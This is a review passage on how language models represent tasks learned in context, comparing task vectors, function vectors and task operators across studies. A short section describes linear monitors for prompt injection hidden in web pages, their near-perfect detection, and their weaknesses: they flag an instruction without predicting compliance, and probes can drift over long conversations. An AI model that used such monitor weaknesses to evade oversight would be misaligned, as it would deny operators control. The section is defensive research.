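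The loss in the third row may be small because outputs can get information directly from their inputs, without going through the separator, as Bakalova and colleagues found in Gemma-2. Cutting the connection in the first row left accuracy at about 38%, well below the score with no demonstrations, so the cut did more than withhold information. It may also have disrupted how the model processes the prompt's format. Bakalova and colleagues kept the format intact by using replacement prompts with the same separators.

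The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the original outputs. Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified active at the final position, and replaced the outputs of all others with averages from ordinary text. The model's preference for the right label disappeared as completely as when they kept random heads or none. When they used averages from closely matched prompts instead, keeping a slightly larger set of identified heads preserved about 60% of the preference, far more than keeping random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt's main result depends less on the choice of replacement, because it held when they replaced outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head.

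Removing heads one at a time can also hide a mechanism. In Qwen3-4B, removing 20 of the heads that look up labels together reduced the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.74, but removing any one of them reduced it by at most 0.09.

### Does the model infer the task before applying it?

For mappings such as country to capital, large language models mostly do infer the task from the examples. The last token collects the relation from the demonstrations and the query from its own position, and neither process depends on which examples the prompt contains. This separation is close to the one Hendel and colleagues proposed.

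The separation isn't complete, because the query's state picks up the type of input from the demonstrations before the last token reads it. Bakalova and colleagues traced the routes between positions but not the perceptrons within each position, so they don't explain how the model applies the relation once it arrives. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) offers a hint from addition problems whose answers are all one too high. In Gemma-2 9B, a few heads at the last equals sign may write "add one" into the residual stream for later layers to carry out, but the study did not test those later steps.

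When the labels are arbitrary, inferring the task is much harder to separate from applying it. The prompt's mapping from classes to labels stays spread across the label positions, and the model needs the query's class to select which labels to read. This resembles the similarity vote more than a single task vector. But the model still has to compare sentences on the right feature, such as sentiment rather than topic. Cho and colleagues found that the heads that matched correctly differed partly between datasets, so choosing the feature may itself be a limited form of task inference.

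## Which tasks does a single vector fail to capture?

A single vector fails most clearly when the right operation depends on the query. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C", the task is to swap the case of each letter, so the model has to uppercase some queries and lowercase others. Llama-7B does this perfectly with ten demonstrations. When a task vector replaces the demonstrations, the model can still output the right letter, but it gets the case right only about half the time.

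Dong, Jiang and colleagues predicted this result from a theory of what a task vector contains and report it in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*.

### A task vector as one blended demonstration

Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, a weighted sum of the original ones. For "hot → cold, up → down", that demonstration would pair a blend of "hot" and "up" with a blend of "cold" and "down".

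They derive this from a simplified transformer. Its attention is linear, which means that a head's weights don't have to sum to one, and it has no perceptrons. Inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, and each task is a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. Let the columns of $X$ be the demonstrated inputs and the columns of $Y$ the demonstrated outputs. Up to a constant factor, the best single layer of this kind predicts $W'x$ for a query $x$, where

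$$W' = YX^\top = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations' squared errors gives this estimate of $W$. The estimate is also close to the similarity vote, since $W'x = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$, where $x_i \cdot x$ measures similarity.

Dong and colleagues imitate prompts with arrows by inserting an empty token between each input and its output. They prove that training can settle on a solution in which this token's state is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. With weights $\beta$, the state consists of $X\beta$, the weighted sum of the inputs, and $Y\beta$, the weighted sum of the outputs. The small models they trained ended up with parameters close to this solution.

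In these small models, the sum at the arrow does not improve predictions, and prompts without arrow tokens work equally well. The sum helps only if training randomly drops tokens, because it can then replace lost demonstrations. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalization disturb large language models in a way similar to dropped tokens, which would help explain why those models also form task vectors.

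Their evidence from a large model is indirect. They used gradients to estimate which connections between positions matter for the answer. Each demonstrated output received information mainly from its own pair, and the final arrow then received information from all the outputs, just before the layer where injecting a task vector works best. This agrees with the routes that Bakalova and colleagues traced in Gemma-2. But the final arrow would also need information from all the outputs if the model were inferring a rule, so the pattern does not show that the result acts as a demonstration.

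If a task vector is one demonstration, it is an unusually good one. These are accuracies for Llama-13B, with the vector taken from ten demonstrations:

| Task group | One ordinary demonstration | Task vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Algorithmic | 73.7% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| Linguistic | 56.2% | 85.2% |
| Mixed directions | 44.8% | 50.7% |

The vector beats one ordinary demonstration by 29 percentage points on linguistic tasks. This gap is consistent with the conjecture, because a blend of ten pairs could be clearer than any one of them. But a vector that encoded the rule would show the same advantage.

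### What one demonstration cannot express

When the vector replaces the demonstrations, the simplified model has a single pair to learn from, and its estimate becomes

$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single direction. For any query $x$, the prediction is $Y\beta$ multiplied by the number $X\beta \cdot x$. The query can change only the prediction's size and sign. Ten separate demonstrations don't have this limit, because the sum of ten such matrices can have rank up to ten.

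Dong and colleagues apply this to tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse. Such a task has to send $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W$ does both, so that $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, and neither is zero. Both $x$ and $y$ then lie along the one direction that $W$ can produce, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. It follows that

$$x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = cy = c^2x$$

so $c^2 = 1$, and either $y = x$ or $y = -x$. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap any other pair.

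Letter case shows what goes wrong. Let $(1,0)$ stand for "a" and $(0,1)$ for "A", with the demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a". Kept separate, they give

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns each letter into the other. Blended in equal parts, they become one pair with $(½,½)$ as both input and output. The estimate then sends both "a" and "A" to $(¼,¼)$, a tie between the two cases.

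The ICLR 2026 version of the paper renames the conjecture from "Linear Combination" to "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". Its abstract describes the demonstration as "distilled" from the original ones and no longer mentions a linear combination. This weakens the claim about how the vector forms, but the limit still holds because any single pair gives a rank-one matrix.

### Mappings that run both ways

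Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. In the last two columns, demonstrations and queries come from both directions:

| Mapping | Forward: prompt | Forward: vector | Backward: prompt | Backward: vector | Mixed: prompt | Mixed: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
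| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present tense to gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present tense to past perfect | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
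| Antonyms | | | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying | | | | | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Letter case gives the clearest result. The vector works in each direction separately, and the full prompt works on the mixture, so neither the operations nor the demonstrations can explain the vector's drop to 0.55.

The other mixtures are harder to interpret because ordinary prompting is also less accurate on them. Llama-7B converts verbs between present and past almost perfectly in either direction, but it scores only 0.52 on the mixture, even with all ten demonstrations in the prompt. A vector can't be expected to capture a task that the model has barely inferred. But the vector still does worse than the prompt, keeping between about half and two-thirds of its accuracy on the translation and verb mixtures, compared with 88% on antonyms.

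### Is rank really the reason?

The rank-one argument rules out tasks that a single vector can capture. With the uppercase vector, Llama-7B gets 91% of the capital letters right. If the vector limited the model to a rank-one matrix, its highest-scoring word could only be one of two, depending on the sign of $X\beta \cdot x$, so it could never produce 26 different capital letters.

The letter must therefore come from the query and from what the model learned in training, while the vector determines what to do with it. The simplified model leaves this out, because its answer starts from zero and depends entirely on the demonstrations. Once the model can copy the letter, a rank-one correction is enough to swap the case. Suppose that a lowercase letter is $\ell + c$ and its capital is $\ell - c$, where $\ell$ identifies the letter and $c$, a vector of length one at right angles to $\ell$, marks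 the case. The matrix $I - 2cc^\top$ turns each into the other. Here $I$ copies its input, and $-2cc^\top$ is the rank-one correction.

Real models may not represent letters so neatly, but the example shows that the simplified model's limit of one demonstration doesn't necessarily apply to a language model that has already learned the alphabet.

Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, extends the theory to conclude that a fixed vector must fail even on one-way word mappings such as inflection. In GPT-2-large, vectors extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method did fail, with accuracy of at most 0.10 on every task. But in Llama-7B, extracted vectors reached 0.78 to 0.95 on the same four kinds of forward inflection (see the table above), which contradicts the general claim. Jhingran's own results also contradict it, since a fixed vector trained for each task in GPT-2-large scored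 0.45 to 0.65 on forward inflection, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for prompting. The extracted vectors therefore failed in GPT-2-large more because of the model or the extraction method than because of rank.

The mixed letter-case result may also have a simpler cause. Hendel and colleagues save the arrow's state after a dummy query. If the dummy query is "B", the model may already have worked out that the next letter should be lowercase. Injecting this state into other prompts would then lowercase every query, which would be right half the time. In that case, the model would have inferred the swapping task correctly, but the procedure would have saved only its result for one query.

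Sorting the errors by the case of the dummy query would test this. If a vector from "B" lowercases everything and a vector from "b" uppercases everything, the extraction is at fault. If either vector produces both cases at random, the saved state lacks the rule for choosing between them. The accuracies Dong and colleagues report fit either outcome.

### Are antonyms an exception?

Under the theory, a single vector can succeed when $y = -x$, and Dong and colleagues place antonyms in this category. That equation is an odd description of words such as "happy" and "sad". Both are adjectives that describe moods, and they appear in many of the same sentences, so a model should represent them as similar in most respects and opposite in only one.

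It doesn't help to weaken the claim so that only the part that differs between the two words changes sign. The words then have the form $\ell + c$ and $\ell - c$, like a lowercase letter and its capital. If this form were enough for antonyms, it should also have been enough for letter case.

Perhaps a single vector captures the antonym task because it is one task rather than a mix of two. "Give the opposite" is the same instruction for "happy" and for "sad", and language models have seen many examples of it in training, so the vector doesn't have to encode which way to convert the word. Swapping case can also be stated as a single rule, but ordinary text contains far more examples of uppercasing and lowercasing separately.

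Antonyms are difficult to capture in GPT-2. Jhingran's trained fixed vector kept 60% of the prompt's accuracy on antonyms in GPT-2-large, less than on any of the four forward inflections. Jhingran also trained a small network that takes a summary of the demonstrations and computes a different update for each query. It matched prompting on most forward inflections but scored only 0.35 on antonyms in the larger GPT-2-XL, where prompting scored 0.80.

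Jhingran attributes this to antonyms being arbitrary pairs, which an added vector can't supply if the model hasn't learned them. But with ten demonstrations, GPT-2-XL names the right antonym for 80% of new words, so these methods fail to bring out knowledge the model already has. The study covers only two models from one old family. It also tests each direction of a mapping separately, so its results don't show whether the trained network would work on a mixture of directions.

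### Composite tasks and negation

Tikhonov and colleagues tested task vectors on a large collection of tasks and found that the vectors' effectiveness varied significantly with the type of task. They conclude that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

One vector can sometimes hold two steps. When Todd and colleagues added and subtracted function vectors, the resulting vector could make the model select the last country in a list and name its capital. Single vectors may fail on other tasks because the last token of the prompt doesn't yet hold everything the model will need, especially when the answer has several parts.

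Two related negation tasks gave very different results. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) used sentences from online reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, here "not", and the other was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. They extracted task vectors and function vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and scored only the queries that each model answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

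The vectors preserved up to 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen3-4B's when the task was to find the negating word. They preserved between 0% and 50% when the task was to identify the scope of the negation, depending on the model and the required answer format. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on the scope task.

Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the failure on scope: the answers usually contain several words, and the models may not learn what scope is from examples. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word of the scope. In that format, GPT-J scored 24.5% even with demonstrations, while a simple baseline reached 56.9%. GPT-J had probably not learned the task from its prompt, so there was little task information for a vector to capture.

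Qwen3-4B is a better test because, with demonstrations, it copied out the scope correctly 76.0% of the time, well above the baseline's 55.7%. The vectors still failed to reproduce at least half of those correct answers.

The success on the negating word also doesn't show that the vector encodes a rule for finding it. The negating word was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector could do well by promoting these three answers. With demonstrations, both models scored slightly below the simple baseline for this task.

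### Can better extraction fix the failures?

Some failures come from how researchers extract the vector. For example, a vector taken from a single prompt is noisy. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that task vectors from different prompts for the same task vary less as the number of demonstrations grows, and that their average consistently works better than the individual vectors.

The choice and weighting of attention heads also matter. A function vector gives every selected head the same weight and ignores the rest. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave each of GPT-J's heads its own weight. The method summed the heads' weighted outputs within each layer and added the result to that layer's output. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights until the model gave the right answers on shuffled-label prompts.

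This method had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 tasks with and without demonstrations in the prompt. Without demonstrations, the results included:

| Task | Function vector | Task vector | Optimized head weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product to company | 29.3% | 28.7% | 66.4% |
| English to French | 23.4% | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| Person to occupation | 4.3% | 8.1% | 36.3% |
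| Synonym | 2.7% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| Person to sport | 2.7% | 12.6% | 16.0% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

The heads evidently carry more information about these tasks than the standard function vector extracts. But the method adds 28 vectors, one in each layer, so it doesn't show that a single better vector would do as well. Saglam and colleagues also trained the weights on correct answers, so the weights, like the trained vectors of Yang and colleagues, may supply information that the demonstrations alone did not.

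Optimized vectors still perform poorly on some tasks. GPT-J matched athletes to their sports 85.5% of the time when prompted with five demonstrations, but only 16.0% of the time with the optimized vectors alone. Saglam and colleagues describe shuffling the labels in their language benchmark, so the five demonstrations probably paired athletes with the wrong sports. Bakalova and colleagues likewise found that Gemma-2 needed only a list of people and sports for this task. The vectors may therefore fail to convey even what kind of answer this task requires.

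Saglam and colleagues also tested small transformers trained to predict the values of numerical functions, tasks that no word describes. The models predicted much less accurately when prompts were longer than any in training. The optimized weights largely restored accuracy, whereas function vectors helped only somewhat on linear functions. However, the demonstrations were still in the prompt, so the added vectors may have helped the models handle long prompts without encoding the function.

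Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, let the vector depend on the query. They run the model on a set of unlabeled queries, with and without demonstrations. Let $h_{\text{with}}$ and $h_{\text{without}}$ be the last token's final states in the two runs. They then fit a matrix $M$ so that

$$h_{\text{with}} - h_{\text{without}} \approx M\,h_{\text{without}}$$

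For a new query, the "linear task vector" method runs the model without demonstrations and adds $M\,h_{\text{without}}$ to the model's final state. This improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods across eight classification benchmarks and five models.

Despite the name, it is a matrix that produces a different vector for each query, so in principle it could lowercase one letter and uppercase another. It also acts after the last layer. Its success therefore shows that the effect of the demonstrations can be predicted from the query's own state, but not that the model stores the task as a vector in its middle layers.

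In Dong and colleagues' theory, one vector acts as one demonstration, so they propose using several vectors to supply several demonstrations. They replaced the arrow's state in every demonstration of a short prompt, as well as at the end. On mixed-direction tasks in Llama-13B, with one to four demonstrations in the prompt, this improved on a single vector by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The improvement fits the theory, but the extra vectors should have helped much more if rank were the main obstacle.

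The other improved methods have no reported results on mixed letter case, the task where better extraction would be most informative.

### When the task is not in one place

When given examples, models can reverse a list or remove its duplicates, but fixed vectors mostly fail to capture these tasks too. Xiong and colleagues show that the model contains the missing information and that this information does not depend on the query.

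They start from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. Let $u'$ be the head's output at some position if it ignores the demonstrations, and $u$ its output if it reads them. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that stays on other tokens and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the demonstrations, $w$ is 0.7, so the demonstrations both add $b$ and shrink everything else the head reports.

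Xiong and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over a set of other queries, for every head and at many positions. They apply these averages to a prompt without demonstrations and call the result a task operator. The averages stay fixed, but the effect still varies with the query because $w$ multiplies whatever the head is currently reading.

| Model and task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
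|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reverse | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, remove duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, reverse | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, remove duplicates | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |

Without demonstrations or any intervention, both models score zero on these tasks. The operator's parameters come from other queries, so they can't contain the answers. The demonstrations therefore mostly contribute information about the task in general, as the latent-variable account requires.

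However, that information is spread across token positions. In Qwen3-4B, applying the operator only at the prompt template's fixed tokens was enough for translation and uppercasing, but it reversed just 7.8% of lists. Also applying it to the query's words and the generated answer raised this to 39.1%, close to the 43.8% achieved with demonstrations. For such tasks, the failure of a single vector at the last token is weak evidence about whether the model has inferred the task.

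An operator that acts on nearly every head is also weaker evidence for a task representation than a single vector is. It reproduces nearly the whole effect of the demonstrations, and a model could produce that effect without representing the rule as a unit anywhere.

### When the vector outperforms the prompt

A vector can also make a model perform a task that the demonstrations fail to convey. Jhingran found that GPT-2-large turned past-tense verbs into the present only 18% of the time after ten demonstrations. A single trained vector raised this to 62%, and the network that adapts to each query reached 89%. The model could already perform the operation but did not infer it from the examples.

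The network worked only on tasks it had been trained on. When Jhingran trained it on three tasks and gave it demonstrations of a fourth, it scored between 0% and 3%. When it was given the demonstration summary for a different task, it scored at most 6% on the task being tested. It had learned to recognize which of its training tasks the demonstrations came from and to make GPT-2 perform that task.

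## Does the model keep a task representation throughout the prompt?

We might expect a model that infers the task from its demonstrations to form one representation early in the prompt and refine it as it processes the rest. The latent-variable formula also suggests this, since the estimate $p(t \mid S)$ changes with each new demonstration and remains available in between.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that after the first demonstration, a linear decoder can identify the task from almost any of the prompt's format tokens. But a state that makes the model perform the task when inserted into another prompt forms reliably only at the token just before an answer.

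### Two measurements at the same tokens

The prompts present each demonstration as a question and an answer on separate lines, such as "Q: true" and "A: false". The five format tokens in each demonstration are "Q", a colon, a line break, "A" and a second colon. These tokens are the same for every task, so any information about the task in their states must have come from elsewhere in the prompt.

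Li and colleagues took two measurements at these tokens:

1. They trained a linear decoder to name the task from the token's state. Each combination of layer and position had its own decoder, with 100 examples per task, and they tested it on a quarter of the examples that they had held out.
2. They inserted the token's state into a zero-shot prompt, following Hendel and colleagues' procedure with a dummy query. A state from "A" replaced the state at "A", a state from the line break replaced the state at the line break, and so on. They searched for the best layer separately for each position.

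They used the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, then repeated the experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Each prompt contained 0 to 32 demonstrations of one of 14 simple tasks. Some tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, came from Todd and colleagues. Others were operations on short lists, such as choosing the middle word or counting the colours.

Once the prompt contained one complete demonstration, the decoders could identify the task almost perfectly at all five format tokens. But on most tasks, inserting states from four of those tokens restored almost none of the models' accuracy. Inserting states from the second colon, where the answer begins, restored much of it.

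A few tasks were exceptions, including choosing the first of five words and picking out the colour from a list such as "blue, dolphin, swan". Li and colleagues think these partial successes arose because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the query. A state that only made the model repeat the start of the query would therefore get some answers right.

A transformer's state at a token doesn't depend on anything that comes later. The state at the second colon of the ninth demonstration is therefore the same as if the prompt had ended there, after eight complete demonstrations and a query. So a working task vector forms before each answer in the prompt, is mostly absent from the next few format tokens, and forms again before the next answer. Li and colleagues call such representations "just-in-time".

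### What the decoder may be reading

The decoder only has to tell 14 known tasks apart, and it might identify many of them from the prompt's vocabulary alone. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the decoding with nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as choosing the first word, reversing the list or moving its first word to the end. Accuracy remained high, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain the decoder's success.

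The nine tasks still differ in the length of their lists and answers. Three take five words and return one, two reverse or shift three words, two reverse or shift five, and the other two each have a unique combination of lengths. A decoder that used only these lengths could sort the tasks into five groups. If it then guessed within each group, it would identify the task correctly five times out of nine, or 56% of the time. To do better, it would need information about the operation, such as which word in the list the answer repeats.

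### Is the difference between the tokens absolute?

When a state from "Q" fails to work at "Q", the state may lack the necessary information, or the model may be unable to use that information from that position. The second explanation can't hold for every vector, because Yang and colleagues trained vectors that worked at arbitrary positions.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues moved states between positions, leaving out queries whose answer was their first word. States from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks when inserted at the second colon, so they contain some usable task information. In Qwen3, states from the second colon also had some effect when inserted at several other positions. Inserting each state only at its original position had therefore exaggerated the contrast between tokens.

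The signal that identifies the task is also still present, in much the same form, at the token where the working vector appears. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Li and colleagues trained a decoder on the first four format tokens and tested it on the second colon, using both simple and longer tasks. The decoder correctly identified every task outside the list operations. Among the list operations, it was right 74.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

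This doesn't show that the signal helps the vector work. Researchers could test that by taking a working vector, removing the directions the decoder reads, and checking whether the vector still restores the task.

Function vectors gave the same pattern as task vectors in Qwen3, but Li and colleagues couldn't get them to restore any tasks in Gemma 3. They suspect that the added vector is too weak because of how Gemma 3 normalizes its states and the growing size of its residual stream. The Gemma 3 results therefore come only from task vectors.

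### More demonstrations make a better vector

On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from the second colon improved as the number of demonstrations grew. Accuracy with the vector rose roughly in proportion to accuracy under ordinary prompting. The latent-variable account predicts this, but a vector that merely averaged the demonstrations would also become less noisy with more of them.

In Gemma 3, the vectors also tended to vary less and become shorter with more demonstrations, as if they were settling on a stable value. In some Qwen3 models they varied more and became longer, so vectors can improve without stabilizing.

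The two exceptions among the 14 tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". Gemma 3 models got much better at these tasks with more demonstrations, but even vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the normal accuracy. Numerical answers alone don't explain the difficulty, because vectors did improve on giving a word's length and the position of a colour in a list.

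Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single state may not capture or be able to restart. The zero-shot prompt may be part of the reason. With no demonstrations before the list, the model can't treat "gold" and "indigo" as colours to count while it reads them, so the remaining layers at the colon must do all the counting. The same restriction applies to finding a colour's position, but that requires locating only one word.

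The difficulty also depends on the model. In Qwen3, vectors recovered less than half of the normal accuracy on the same two counting tasks, as well as on English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words.

### Answers with several parts

The simple tasks can't show how long a vector's effect lasts, because their answers are so short. Li and colleagues therefore added ten tasks with longer answers, such as giving three antonyms or reversing a list, and six that combine different tasks. In one of the combined tasks, the model has to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation, in that order, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes".

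They inserted the vector at the second colon, as before, and scored each part of the answer separately. With the vector, the model could produce the whole answer on some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a list, but only the first part on the combined tasks. In the example, it would get "lower" right and then fail on the capital and the translation.

The missing information turned out to be at the commas in the answer. Li and colleagues inserted states at the comma before a later part and measured accuracy on the part that followed:

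| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

A state from one comma barely improved accuracy on the parts after the next comma, where it stayed below 2%. The model thus seems to represent each subtask shortly before performing it, which agrees with Tikhonov and colleagues' conclusion that complex tasks rely on several vectors. The comma states restored less accuracy than single-task vectors do. Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later subtask is spread across the colon and the commas.

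The state at the colon contains some information about the later parts. For example, the decoder correctly identified from this state that the task combined antonyms with product makers, although a vector taken there supports only the first subtask. In a t-SNE plot, vectors for antonyms alone and for antonyms as the first part of a combination formed separate but nearby clusters. Some of this could reflect vocabulary, since a combined prompt also contains words from its other tasks.

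The success on some list tasks is surprising, because Xiong and colleagues found that task vectors almost never made their four models reverse a list. The two studies used different data and mostly different models, and Li and colleagues gave credit for each correct word. Xiong and colleagues also found that the demonstrations can still matter while the model writes its answer. With their task operator, Qwen3-4B correctly removed duplicates from 17.2% of lists. When they stopped applying the operator to the answer's tokens, this fell to 2.3%.

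With an ordinary prompt, the model has little need to store the whole task at one token. The demonstrations remain in context, so attention heads can retrieve relevant information from them each time a new part of the answer begins.

### Does the model use the persistent signal?

Li and colleagues describe the signal that persists between answers as "inert", but their experiments don't establish this. A state that can't restore the task by itself may still contribute in an ordinary prompt, together with the states at many other positions.

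The insertions also came from format tokens, whereas Bakalova and colleagues found that the last token collects the relation mainly from the demonstrated answers. The model may therefore store at those answers much of what it has inferred, and combine it only at the colon. If so, most of the inference happens before the task vector forms.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of models failing to use information they have. They arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence of words produced by moving between neighbouring squares. The models' internal states for these words gradually came to reflect the grid. The prompt then gave a few examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and a new word to apply it to.

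Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models reached only about 40% accuracy on the smaller, 16-word grid and generally did worse on the larger one. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so those models could learn the rule from the examples but had trouble using a grid they had to infer. However, the words' states reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence, so some of the information may have been missing where the models needed it.

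### Monitoring the current task

A decoder that can identify the task at any point in a prompt seems useful for monitoring models, especially those that read untrusted text. A web page might contain a hidden instruction, and an operator would want to know if the model had started following it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built a monitor to detect this in *Get my drift?*. They recorded the state of the last token before and after the model read an outside document, and trained a linear classifier on the difference.

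At the best layer, the classifier scored at least 0.99 on each of six models, meaning that it rated a document containing a planted instruction as more suspicious than a clean one at least 99% of the time. It also worked on types of attack that were not in its training data.

But the monitor detects that the model has registered an instruction, which is different from carrying it out. Abdelnabi and colleagues also built a second version that measures how far the model's state has moved from the user's original task. The distances were similar whether or not the model followed the planted instruction. This is acceptable for security, since an operator may want to block any document that contains such an instruction. A monitor meant to predict whether the model will follow the instruction would need a different signal.

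The results of Li and colleagues suggest that it also matters when a monitor reads the model's states. If a model activates each subtask only when it reaches it, a single check before the answer could miss the later ones. A monitor would have to check again at each boundary between subtasks, and researchers would have to intervene on the states it reads to confirm that they affect the output.

The meaning of a decoder's output can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a decoder to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a role-play conversation in which the model's character makes claims about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the decoder rated false answers about that subject as more factual than true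 ones, though it stayed mostly correct on general science questions. Li and colleagues trained and tested their task decoders on the same kind of short, regular prompt, so the decoders' near-perfect accuracy may not carry over to long conversations.

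## Is the representation the same when the same task is presented differently?

A model can produce opposites when prompted with a few English word pairs, the instruction "Create an opposing term", a multiple-choice quiz or pairs of French words. If it infers a latent task, it might represent the relation the same way in all four cases, but if it only responds to features of the prompt, the representation should change with those features.

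Changing the presentation is the strictest test of whether a model has inferred a latent task. Prompts of one kind always present the relation with the same layout, language and form of answer, so a vector extracted from them can contain all of these. Todd and colleagues tested function vectors in other templates, but changed only the markers, punctuation and line breaks around the inputs and outputs.

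The test is whether a vector from one presentation makes the model perform the task in another, and whether the model uses the same attention heads and forms a similar vector in both. The second part is needed because a vector can transfer even if the model would normally have formed a different one.

### Function vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extracted function vectors from written instructions and compared them with vectors from demonstrations. They used 50 tasks, most from Todd and colleagues, and 12 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

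They had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, read examples of each task and write instructions for it, such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each smaller model, they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy. They then averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 successful prompts, each with an instruction and a query.

To score the heads, they also needed prompts that didn't convey the task. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with uninformative text of about the same length and probability under the model. They did this in three ways, illustrated here for "Create an opposing term":

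1. Sample random tokens, each about as probable as the one it replaces, such as "Success bearings line example".
2. Take a fragment of real text from Wikipedia, such as "The adult cattle egret".
3. Take an instruction for another task, such as "Change to past state".

The rest of the procedure followed Todd and colleagues' method. Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's score over the three baselines and built the vector from the top 20 heads.

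In the best models, the instruction vector raised zero-shot accuracy from under 20% to over 50%. The instructions themselves gave 83% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and 85% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector reproduced much but not all of their effect. The vector generally worked better in instruction-tuned models. On prompts with shuffled demonstrations, instruction vectors did much worse than demonstration vectors.

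### Different heads, or different baselines?

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, both with and without the additional training. The models have 672 and 1,024 heads, respectively, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but most of the heads are different.

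Some of the difference may come from the baselines. Shuffled-label prompts still show the type of answer, so a head that conveys only the answer type should score low. The baselines for instructions usually remove that information, so the same head could score high. The two procedures might select different heads even if the model represented the relation in the same way. For the capitals task, a baseline instruction such as "Name a city" would be closer to the shuffled-label baseline, because it keeps the type of answer and removes the relation.

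Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one presentation (instructions or demonstrations) and recording those heads' outputs on the other. These vectors were less accurate than ordinary function vectors. They usually lost less accuracy when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs recorded on demonstrations than the other way around. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role with demonstrations, and that the heads used for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

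They support this with the average effect of each set of heads on the probability of the right answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the effects were:

| Heads chosen with | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0139 | 0.0018 |
| Instructions | 0.0029 | 0.0036 |

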